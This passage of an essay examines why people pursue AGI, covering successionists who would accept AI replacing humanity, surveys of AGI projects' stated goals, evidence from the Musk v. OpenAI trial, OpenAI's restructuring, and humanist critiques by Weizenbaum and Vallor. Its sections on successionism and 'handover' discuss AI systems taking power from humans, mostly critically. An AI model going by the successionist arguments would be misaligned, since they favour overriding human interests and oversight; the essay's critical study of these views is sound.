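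About a hundred people attended Faggella's symposium on the idea in June 2025, at a $30 million San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes another symposium in New York that September. When former member of Congress Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

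The growth test is the less demanding of the two. An engineer could probably measure whether a system keeps growing, but a cancer also grows, and a self-improving computer virus might pass. The judgment therefore depends mostly on consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, and concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate. They cautioned that the list could not settle the question, because the theories might be wrong.

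Faggella accepts that today's race is reckless, and he wants governments to coordinate. His own standards should make him one of the most cautious people in the field, because he would hand over the world only to a conscious and morally excellent machine, and he can't yet recognise one.

### Does evolution give anyone a reason?

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, grandfather of the Julian Huxley who popularised transhumanism, argued in an 1893 lecture on evolution and ethics that society makes moral progress by combating "the cosmic process", not by imitating it. Evolution also produced the tapeworm, which does well without the gut its ancestors had. It favours whatever leaves more descendants. The fact that something will win, or that its victory would continue a long trend, doesn't show that it deserves to win.

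De Garis, Sutton and Verdon all come close to ignoring this, but a careful successionist can accept it fully. She can say that she values knowledge, beauty and happiness for their own sake, and that evolution matters only because it shows that humans are not the last beings who can have them. De Garis's story makes this kind of argument, since it relies on the listener's love of Beethoven rather than on the direction of natural selection.

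This reply rescues the argument only if the successors will actually have the knowledge, beauty and happiness that are supposed to make them good, and the trend of the past three billion years can't settle whether they will. De Garis says we are too stupid to judge what artilects would achieve, but then we can't know that it would be worth our grandchildren's lives. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* uses the same ignorance to argue the opposite, that people should care about a future only so far as they can still recognise it as human. That seems too strict, since a medieval peasant might not recognise much in our world.

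### Would the successors feel anything?

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined a future full of economic and technological marvels with nobody conscious there to enjoy them. He called it "a Disneyland without children". If the successors were not conscious, most successionists would have to agree that the handover was a catastrophe.

Minsky dismissed the worry that machines might not be conscious. He thought that arguments against machine consciousness assumed what they set out to prove, that machines lack some spark nobody can detect. If a machine could look at a problem in several ways, notice when it was stuck and try another approach, he wrote, "you'd certainly think it was conscious." Goertzel goes further in *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010), which lists panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness.

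Successionists would have to show that the machines have experiences at least as rich as ours, and neither reply does. Today's chatbots already do much of what Minsky described, yet many people who use them daily still doubt that they feel anything. And if even a stone has awareness, every future will contain awareness, so its presence can't show that one future is better than another.

Minsky was right that nobody has proved the opposite. Researchers are undecided. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers for a paper published in 2025, and the median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. That leaves a 30 per cent chance that none would exist by then, and even if some did, the ones in charge might not be among them.

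Successionists who take the cosmic view have a particular reason to wait, because Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed also applies to them. Spending a few centuries finding out whether machines can feel would lose almost none of the value the cosmos could hold, while replacing people with machines that can't feel would destroy nearly everything these successionists care about.

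### People who would rather not be replaced

De Garis's Terrans complain that the Cosmists are gambling with other people's lives as well as their own. Killing people who don't want to die is murder, whatever comes after, and hardly any successionist defends it. The usual scenario is gentler. Humans, whom Moravec casts as the machines' parents, fade away, perhaps because they have fewer children each generation and leave more and more of the world to machines. About two-thirds of people already live in countries where women, without being forced, have too few children to replace the population.

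The successionists' best reply to the objection about consent is that no generation has ever asked the previous one for permission. Many of our ancestors would have rejected us if they had seen how we live. Older people can't veto their grandchildren's opinions either, and few people think they should be able to. Sutton similarly told Patel that most people have never had much influence over where the world was heading.

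This reply has some force, because a right to stop all change would freeze the world. But a few companies would make the successors Sutton has in mind, while billions of couples, with every kind of belief, raise the next generation of children. The old also usually live out their lives among those children. The reply also works only if humanity fades voluntarily. If people had fewer children because machines had taken their incomes, their consent would count for much less.

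### Taking humanity's side

Page's insult comes from "speciesism", a word the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 for prejudice against animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that favouring a being simply because it is human is like favouring someone because he is white, and that what matters is whether a being can suffer. Successionists extend this argument to machines. They argue that if a digital mind can think and feel as we do, or more so, preferring people to it is mere bias in favour of one's own kind.

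Bernard Williams defended the bias in favor of humans in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He denied that it resembles racism. Racists, he argued, nearly always feel they must offer some further reason, such as that the others are stupid or dangerous, and these reasons turn out to be false, whereas "She's a human being" is usually reason enough to help someone in trouble. He also denied that humans could turn out to be unimportant from a cosmic point of view, because things can only matter to somebody and the universe isn't somebody. On that view, de Garis's "big picture", in which the end of one species on a small planet hardly counts, is only a human perspective that some people have found impressive.

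Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who studied humanity without prejudice and concluded that the world would be better without it. He thought the right question to ask any humans who agreed was which side they were on.

Singer answered that people ask the same question in wartime, to make anyone who doubts their own side's cause look like a traitor. This is the strongest objection to Williams, because loyalty has often served bad causes, and it is a good reason not to mistreat a conscious machine because it isn't human. But in Williams's example the aliens already exist, and AGI doesn't. Nobody wrongs a machine by not building it, unless one thinks that failing to create a happy being is a loss in itself, the disputed premise in Bostrom's argument about space. So the charge of speciesism matters for how people should treat digital minds, but it gives very little support to creating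 them as replacements.

The economist Robin Hanson replies by accepting partiality towards one's own and claiming that it is a reason to favour the machines. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson counts as a descendant any later thing that resembles you because you caused it to. He says that DNA is only one way to pass on a resemblance and that AIs are inheriting almost everything they can from human culture, so people who favour their own descendants should favour AIs too.

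One reader objected that people love humanity in general and the particular people they have relationships with, not descendants as such. Hanson also writes that the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants". Our biological children and grandchildren are descendants too, so any AI that pushed them aside would fail Hanson's own test.

### How many researchers agree

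No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome succession. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of the field, asking 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but not how they would feel about that outcome. The median answer was 5 per cent.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, wrote in 2023 that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had discussed human extinction with thought it would be morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. He was working from memory, and these were people who chose to discuss the subject with him. De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and each side usually got between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines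 are not typical, though, and accepting a risk of extinction doesn't mean wanting it. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on an essay by David A. Price, who calls people in the industry who hold such views "cheerful apocalyptics" but doesn't count them.

Estimates are also likely to confuse successionism with a more common idea. Scott Alexander distinguishes the two in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. Successionists would let AIs override human interests, whereas "handoverists" would put AIs in power because they expect them to serve human interests better than human rulers do. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and calls successionism a compact description of what AI safety is against. He compares robot legislators to robot rubbish collectors because, on a liberal view, both provide a service.

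thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios report that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Jan Leike of Anthropic rejected the claim that researchers silently agree on a handover, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI argued for keeping human control. thezvi thinks that every plan he has seen for building superintelligence either amounts to a handover or is at least as bad, and that the alternative is not to build it. A researcher who hands over power for humanity's sake doesn't share de Garis's values. But if the AI turned out not to care about people, they could end up in much the same position as if she had.

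## Do the stated motives match the record?

Nobody has a reliable count of successionists, but researchers have twice counted the goals that AGI developers state in public. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched papers, websites and press articles for active AGI projects worldwide and found 45. Three years later, he and two colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, searched more widely and found 72. They concluded that at least 70 had existed in 2017, so nearly all of the increase came from the wider search.

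### What the developers said they wanted

The GCRI researchers counted goals by sorting what people had written into categories. They included only explicit statements by the project or its team, so a parent company's slogans didn't count. They also did not infer goals from context, so a firm that sold AI software to banks was not recorded as seeking profit unless somebody there had said that profit was a goal. One project could have several goals.

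| Stated goal of the AGI | 2017, the 45 projects first found | 2017, all 70 projects now known | 2020, 72 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge, or achieve AGI for its own sake | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Benefit advanced beings, perhaps including the AGI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Make money for its builders | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
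| No goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Companies ran 45 of the 72 projects in 2020, and only three projects (AGi3, Curious AI and Xephor Solutions) gave profit as a goal. Three other corporate projects explicitly rejected it. Nobody said they wanted AGI for military advantage or their own benefit, though the academic literature raises both possibilities.

Stated goals differed sharply between companies and universities. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 aimed to benefit humanity, while 12 of the 15 academic ones aimed to advance knowledge. Two explanations fit these counts. People who want to help humanity may tend to start companies, while curious people tend to stay in universities. Or companies, which need the public's goodwill, and professors, who need research grants, may have learned to describe the same ambition in the way that suits their audience.

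Another weakness of the counts is that classifying goals takes judgement. The researchers classified DeepMind's mention of climate change as helping humanity because of the surrounding sentence, though it could have reflected concern for nature. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby, yet each counts as much as DeepMind. The counts are also out of date, because Anthropic, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory all started after 2020.

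### What the founders wrote in private

The surveys cover only public statements, but *Musk v. OpenAI* made public what the founders of one company had written in private. Elon Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves and betrayed the charity he had helped fund. The three-week trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. Lawyers showed the jury emails, diary entries and some embarrassing text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

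Musk and OpenAI had both been quoting selectively for some time. Musk's lawyers quoted a 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI printed fuller notes of the call in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In those notes, Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company that would still be essentially philanthropic. OpenAI also has an interest in what it prints, so its extracts deserve the same suspicion.

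The two sides hardly disagree about money. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. That August an OpenAI system beat leading professionals at one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Altman testified that Musk then said they had to find far more capital, according to an Associated Press report, *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (AM 870 The Answer, 2026). By December 2018 Musk had left the board and put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google at zero. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote in an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit.

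The founders did believe that AGI would cost more than donors would give, but they didn't need billions immediately. In his private journal for 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't make it move faster at that point. The quarrel that autumn was mostly about who would run the company that raised the billions.

Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares, four seats on the board and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to fade as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. According to OpenAI, he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* reports Brockman's testimony that Musk had disliked lacking control of an earlier company. Musk's fear of a reckless Google could still have been real, and in 2017 he seems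 both to have feared that someone else would control AGI and to have wanted to control it himself.

Sutskever and Brockman questioned the motives of both Musk and Altman in an email headed "Honest Thoughts" on 20 September 2017. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They wrote that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

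Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman were among the people who knew Altman's work best, yet in a private 2017 email to him and Elon Musk they said they couldn't tell what his motive was. Outsiders who read only his essays are unlikely to do better. Altman doesn't explain his motive in the published thread. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over, and Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

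Sutskever and Brockman were just as frank about themselves in the email. They admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't challenged Musk on control earlier. People seldom confess to an unflattering motive they don't have, so this admission is some of the best evidence in the case that money mattered to OpenAI's founders.

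Atkins (2026) reports in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* that Brockman asked himself that question in his journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI denies that anyone ever committed to Musk's terms. In November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted a for-profit company. He also wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then converted it three months later, "it was a lie", and that taking the nonprofit from him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI interprets these passages as Brockman conscientiously refusing to make a promise he might break, while Musk's lawyers interpret them as evidence that he knew what he was about to do.

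Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*. He had invested nothing, and he admitted never making a $100,000 donation he had promised OpenAI in 2015 to encourage other donors (Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026)). The Indian Express adds that Altman gave him a $10 million share of his family office in 2017, and that Brockman owned shares in the chip maker Cerebras while urging OpenAI to buy or merge with it. Brockman told the court that the work was "really about humanity as a whole" and that OpenAI had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history, with more than $150 billion in equity.

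That defence is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI robbed the charity than to the question about motive, since the same decisions enriched both. The journal doesn't prove that money was Brockman's main reason, because many people who believe in their work also wonder how rich it will make them. But it does rule out an account of OpenAI's founding in which money was only a means to buy computers.

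Musk and Brockman also understood that the mission was useful. On the 2017 call Musk said they must tell the story of the conversion without losing the "moral high ground". In January 2018 Brockman called that moral high ground "our biggest tool" and advised trying to remain a nonprofit to keep it. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity and that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He seems to have held this belief and valued its effect on others without seeing a conflict between the two.

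These papers support the race argument better than any other motive that leaders give in public. The founders worried in private about Google and Hassabis, and sometimes about China, much as they did in public. Brockman testified that at a 2015 dinner Musk asked the other guests whether Hassabis was evil. The emails that OpenAI published hardly mention cures or cheap food, but that is weak evidence against those motives, because people negotiating over shares and board seats have little reason to discuss them.

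The court dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI without deciding whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or looted a charity. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as the court's own (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 for different claims (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). Musk insisted afterwards that Altman and Brockman had done what he accused them of and that the only question was when, and he said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a contrivance.

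Months earlier, the judge had found enough evidence for a trial, including "considerable evidence" that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The judge had decided that a jury could reasonably side with either party, not that anyone had done wrong.

### From charity to company

OpenAI's legal structure is easier to study than its founders' intentions because it is documented. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' profits at 100 times their money in the earliest round. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Altman later told Musk that the arrangement also let the board cancel all the shares if safety required it.

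In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and turning the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the change in October 2025 and removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026.

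OpenAI says it sought to restructure because AGI is expensive and investors disliked the old rules. The evidence supports this. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes a letter in which the company conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred investors, and in 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it failed to restructure. The same article reports that a group called Not for Private Gain objected that the plan would remove five of six key safeguards, including the cap and the rule that the mission came before investors' interests.

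Removing the cap tests OpenAI's stated beliefs unusually well, because it matters most if AGI turns out to be as valuable as OpenAI says. Let *V* be everything the company ever pays out, and let *C* be the most that investors and staff could have received under the old rules. The nonprofit would then have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. Now it gets about 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

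*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *C*/0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*

Below that point the nonprofit gains from the new structure, and above it the nonprofit loses. Suppose *C* was $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $1.2 trillion in all, the nonprofit gets $312 billion instead of $200 billion. If AGI brings in $10 trillion, it gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. (These amounts are illustrations. The nonprofit can also receive extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap, while new share issues could shrink its portion.)

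The nonprofit gave up most of the proceeds in the future that OpenAI's founders said they were preparing for, in return for more if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company. A sincere believer could accept that trade if the alternative was to run out of money and let someone else build AGI. An investor who doubted AGI would have had much less reason to care about a cap on returns, so the need to remove it suggests that investors took the prospect of enormous returns seriously, or at least didn't want to rule them out.

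### A bundle of ideologies

Some critics attribute the pursuit of AGI to ideology rather than to money or benevolence. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to one of the movements they now attack, argue that seven related ideologies drive it, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. The first four are transhumanism; extropianism, which is Max More's version of transhumanism; singularitarianism, whose followers look forward to Kurzweil's Singularity; and cosmism. The other three are rationalism, here meaning an online community that tries to improve human reasoning and has long discussed the dangers of AI; effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's time and money; and longtermism, the view that shaping the distant future is one of the most important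 moral tasks.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from the eugenics movement of the early 20th century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Transhumanism replaced selective breeding with technology but kept the ambition to create superior beings and the habit of ranking people by intelligence. The later movements grew up around it and shared its members and donors, and people from these circles then founded or funded the AGI companies. As a result, they argue, AGI developers inherit the eugenicists' contempt for people they think inferior, build systems that harm those people, and use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability. They also raise an engineering objection, independent of this history, that nobody can properly test an undefined, all-purpose machine for safety, so researchers should build systems for specific tasks.

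Several founders of AGI companies have links to people who write about the Singularity and the dangers of AI, or who fund work on them. Shane Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first big investor, through a conference on the Singularity. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to groups working on the dangers of AI, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalists' best-known writer, with interesting many people in AGI and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The same vocabulary appears in the private notes of the September 2017 call, in which Sutskever suggested as OpenAI's mission "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, a term Nick Bostrom popularized, and "friendly" AI is Yudkowsky's phrase.

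Eugenic origins are easy to document for transhumanism, through Julian Huxley, and harder for the other ideologies. They also matter less than they seem to. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and nobody supposes that a scientist who calculates a correlation shares their politics. Gebru and Torres's argument depends on the attitudes having survived along with the ideas. They do have some evidence, including a racist email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' mailing list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023, but one person's email can't explain why thousands of engineers want to build AGI.

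Ozy Brennan, a writer who knows these communities from the inside, replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label groups together people who disagree. Their views on AGI differ widely. Yudkowsky, whom Altman thanked, wants an international ban on building superintelligence. Bostrom put safety before speed in 2003, while the effective accelerationists put speed first and treat effective altruists as enemies. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and don't particularly want AGI. If the label covers both people racing to build AGI and people trying to have it banned, it can't alone explain why a person builds it.

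Torres replies that those who want to ban AGI and those who want to build it quickly mostly share the same picture of a wonderful future with superior minds in it, and differ over how likely disaster is along the way. That is fair for Bostrom and many rationalists, who would like safe superintelligence eventually. But the thesis then describes only what people hope for. Explaining why someone builds AGI now requires something else, such as confidence that they can do it safely or fear of Google.

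Gebru and Torres have a strong case if few people outside these movements have wanted AGI. The GCRI researchers found that only five of 72 projects stated transhumanist goals, although people with unpopular beliefs may leave them off a website. Chinese companies are stronger evidence against Gebru and Torres. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described AGI as its goal and curiosity as a large part of the reason, and Alibaba's chief executive told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim. They may have borrowed the goal from California, but there is little sign that they needed the movements' other beliefs to want it. Brennan's view would gain support if leaders with the same background acted differently because they held different beliefs about risk. This seems to have happened when Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, though personal disagreements also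 played a part.

### AGI as a sales pitch

A more cynical explanation is that talk of AGI is mostly useful for attracting money and attention. In *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, the technology journalist Brian Merchant argues that the promise of AGI helped OpenAI attract investment and attention while it looked for a business model. He adds that it helps sell software to employers who hope to replace workers. In *Artificial Power* (2025), AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". If a machine that will cure cancer and solve climate change is a few years off, objections to the electricity it uses, the jobs it destroys or the size of the company that owns it start to look petty.

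Because nobody agrees on what AGI is, nobody can show that a company has failed to deliver it, and the company can renew its promise every year. In 2020, GCRI researchers found another 39 projects, most of them small companies, that described themselves with words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" but showed little sign of working on either. The researchers suggested that some were using these words to attract attention, and that AGI might already be a valuable brand.

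Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk contains some of the best evidence for Merchant's view. In an update on fundraising, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years. He reported that these people had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He knew that the story about AGI was bringing in money and that it attracted investors more than philanthropists.

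Sutskever plainly believed what he said about AGI. His long private emails from 2017 discuss how many chips it would require and which ideas were still missing, and he thought there was a chance that an overnight experiment could produce it within four years. He was wrong, but the mistake is consistent with sincere belief. The emails are somewhat weaker evidence because he was writing partly to persuade a funder. Brockman's journal had no such purpose. In it, he wondered why Musk wouldn't risk his own fortune on AGI if he truly thought it would "change everything". Brockman was testing whether Musk believed in AGI as much as Brockman did.

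There were also better ways to impress investors in 2010 or 2015 than talking about AGI. DeepMind's business plan confused investors in 2010, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that before ChatGPT most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. The incentives reversed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when chief executives who didn't mention AGI risked looking as if they had fallen behind. The marketing explanation therefore fits newcomers, and how loudly everybody now talks about AGI, much better than it fits the people who started the field's best-known companies.

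Private messages in which leaders admitted that they didn't expect AGI would settle the matter for Merchant, and the lawsuit, which exposed thousands of pages of OpenAI's correspondence to hostile lawyers, doesn't seem to have produced any. Less dramatic evidence would also help. If companies talked most about AGI shortly before raising money, and went quiet when regulators or insurers were listening, that would suggest a pitch. Statements that cost the speaker something point the other way. Until 2025 OpenAI's contract gave it a reason to announce AGI, since Microsoft's rights would then have lapsed, and it never did. (It would have meant a fight with its biggest backer, so this isn't strong evidence of restraint.)

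Marketing and belief can reinforce each other. Investors fund a bold vision, the money makes the vision more plausible, and founders like believing in something that has made them rich. After ten years, a founder may be unable to say whether the belief or the marketing came first.

### When a motive cost something

Some leaders gave something up when a stated motive conflicted with their own interests. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they would surrender equity and personal control to keep working with him, but they then rejected his terms because those gave him control of AGI. They knew this could cost them their largest donor, and he did stop giving. The refusal also suited their wish to run the company themselves, but they made it even though it was expensive and they had just admitted to thinking about their shares.

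When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they made Google promise not to put their technology to military use and to set up an ethics board. They reportedly passed up a larger offer from Facebook. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis and another executive signed the article defending the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He may have changed his mind about the world, as he said, but he would also have lost the laboratory if he had left in protest. Conditions of sale often weaken for this reason.

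Musk's record is mixed in the same way. He pledged $1 billion to OpenAI and gave about $38 million, under 4 per cent. OpenAI says he later turned down shares in its for-profit arm several times. In hindsight that was a sacrifice, but when the arm was set up he had just put OpenAI's chances at zero, and the shares would not have given him control. In 2023 he registered xAI as a benefit corporation. By May 2024, a few months after he first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had dropped that status, CNBC reported in 2025.

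Altman took no shares in OpenAI for years, which makes simple greed an unlikely motive for him, though by his own account he got influence and an interesting life instead. The events of November 2023 are better evidence about OpenAI as a whole. The nonprofit's board removed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Its legal power to do so existed to protect the mission from commercial pressure. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back. His removal had endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion and would have made many employees rich. Many may sincerely have thought that the board was wrong and that Altman was better for the mission, but his return also served their financial interests, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

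Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop if its safeguards fell behind in February 2026, after competitors kept going. Later delays at Anthropic and OpenAI set each company back by some weeks.

People who stopped building AGI made some of the clearest sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting researcher at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo's shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He refused to sign, not knowing that OpenAI would abandon the policy and let him keep the shares after journalists revealed it.

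## Humanist objections: what human beings are for

A sacrifice like Kokotajlo's can show that people mean what they say, but not that they are right about what is good for human beings, which is what humanist critics mostly dispute. These critics can accept that a founder truly wants to cure disease and that the machine would work. They object that the case for AGI treats a person mainly as something that performs tasks and has needs, which leaves out much of what makes a life worth having.

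### Weizenbaum and the tasks machines should not have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned against much of AI because of how people treated a program he had written. ELIZA, which he described in 1966, picked out words from what a person typed and turned them into questions or prompts. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist, so if someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. Although the program understood nothing, his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that such a system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

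In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum explained what disturbed him by separating deciding, which is calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. Once a bank has set its lending rules, a computer can decide who qualifies. But somebody had to choose the rules, and it helps them choose well if they know what it is like to be ashamed of a debt or to lose a house. People learn such things by having bodies, childhoods and other people to love. A computer has had none of this, so Weizenbaum thought its intelligence, however great, would always be alien to human concerns.

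Joseph Weizenbaum concluded that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them. Because this claim is about what machines should do, no benchmark can refute it, whereas the claim that machines will never diagnose an illness is refuted the first time one does.

Weizenbaum objected most strongly to replacing a person with a computer in a role that depends on respect, understanding or love, such as a therapist's, and he called such projects obscene. He also thought that an invention with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee should go ahead only if it meets a pressing human need that people can't readily meet in another way. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would help governments listen to everybody's telephone calls. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the US National Security Agency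 did use it to search recorded calls, but many disabled people also rely on it every day.

By Weizenbaum's test, the argument that AGI would cure diseases is respectable but incomplete. Curing cancer is a pressing need, and AGI has side effects that nobody can foresee, so the argument depends on whether people could find the cures another way. Hassabis's slower path, with more systems like AlphaFold and a later AGI, would have been one such way. The test puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build AGI, but it doesn't forbid building it.

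John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity". McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and replied that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people.

Researchers at Dartmouth College have since run the kind of experiment that McCarthy's reply calls for. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by about half on average among the depressed people who used the chatbot, clearly more than among those on the waiting list. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and staff watched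 the conversations for signs of danger. But for the millions of people who have no therapist, a waiting list is the realistic alternative. Weizenbaum's objection wasn't about results, so the trial doesn't refute it, but it does make the objection harder to accept, because anyone who holds it now has to say that some patients should go without something that probably helps.

Amodei's 2024 essay continues the argument about judges. He points out that the law is meant to be impartial but relies on biased people to interpret phrases like "cruel and unusual punishment". He thinks AI is the first technology that can make broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way. He wants to help judges, not replace them, by giving them AI systems whose biases researchers could examine in a way that nobody can examine a human mind. This is a better position than McCarthy's, and biased sentences do ruin lives.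 But repeatable judgements can still be unjust, since a machine can apply the same bad reading to everybody. Judges who get used to agreeing with the machine may also stop choosing, in Weizenbaum's sense, even though they still sign the sentence.

Weizenbaum also criticised curiosity and the belief that AGI is coming anyway. He had watched young men at MIT sit at computers through the night, hungry and unwashed, and compared them to compulsive gamblers. They were absorbed in small worlds whose laws they had written themselves, and he thought some scientists were attached to their theories in much the same way. He called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves everybody who believes it of responsibility. This criticism fits Hinton's normal excuse very well, but it works less well against Amodei, who thinks AGI is coming and concludes that this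 gives him more responsibility.

### Vallor and the mirror

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who used to work on AI ethics at Google, worries less about which tasks machines should have than about what people come to think of themselves. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares today's AI to a mirror. Companies train a chatbot on an enormous amount of human writing, and it gives back a reflection of the people who wrote it. A reflection can be detailed and useful without a second person behind the glass. Vallor told Nautilus, in *AI Is the Black Mirror*, that thinking is a set of experiences, and that thinking without experience "is like water without the hydrogen".

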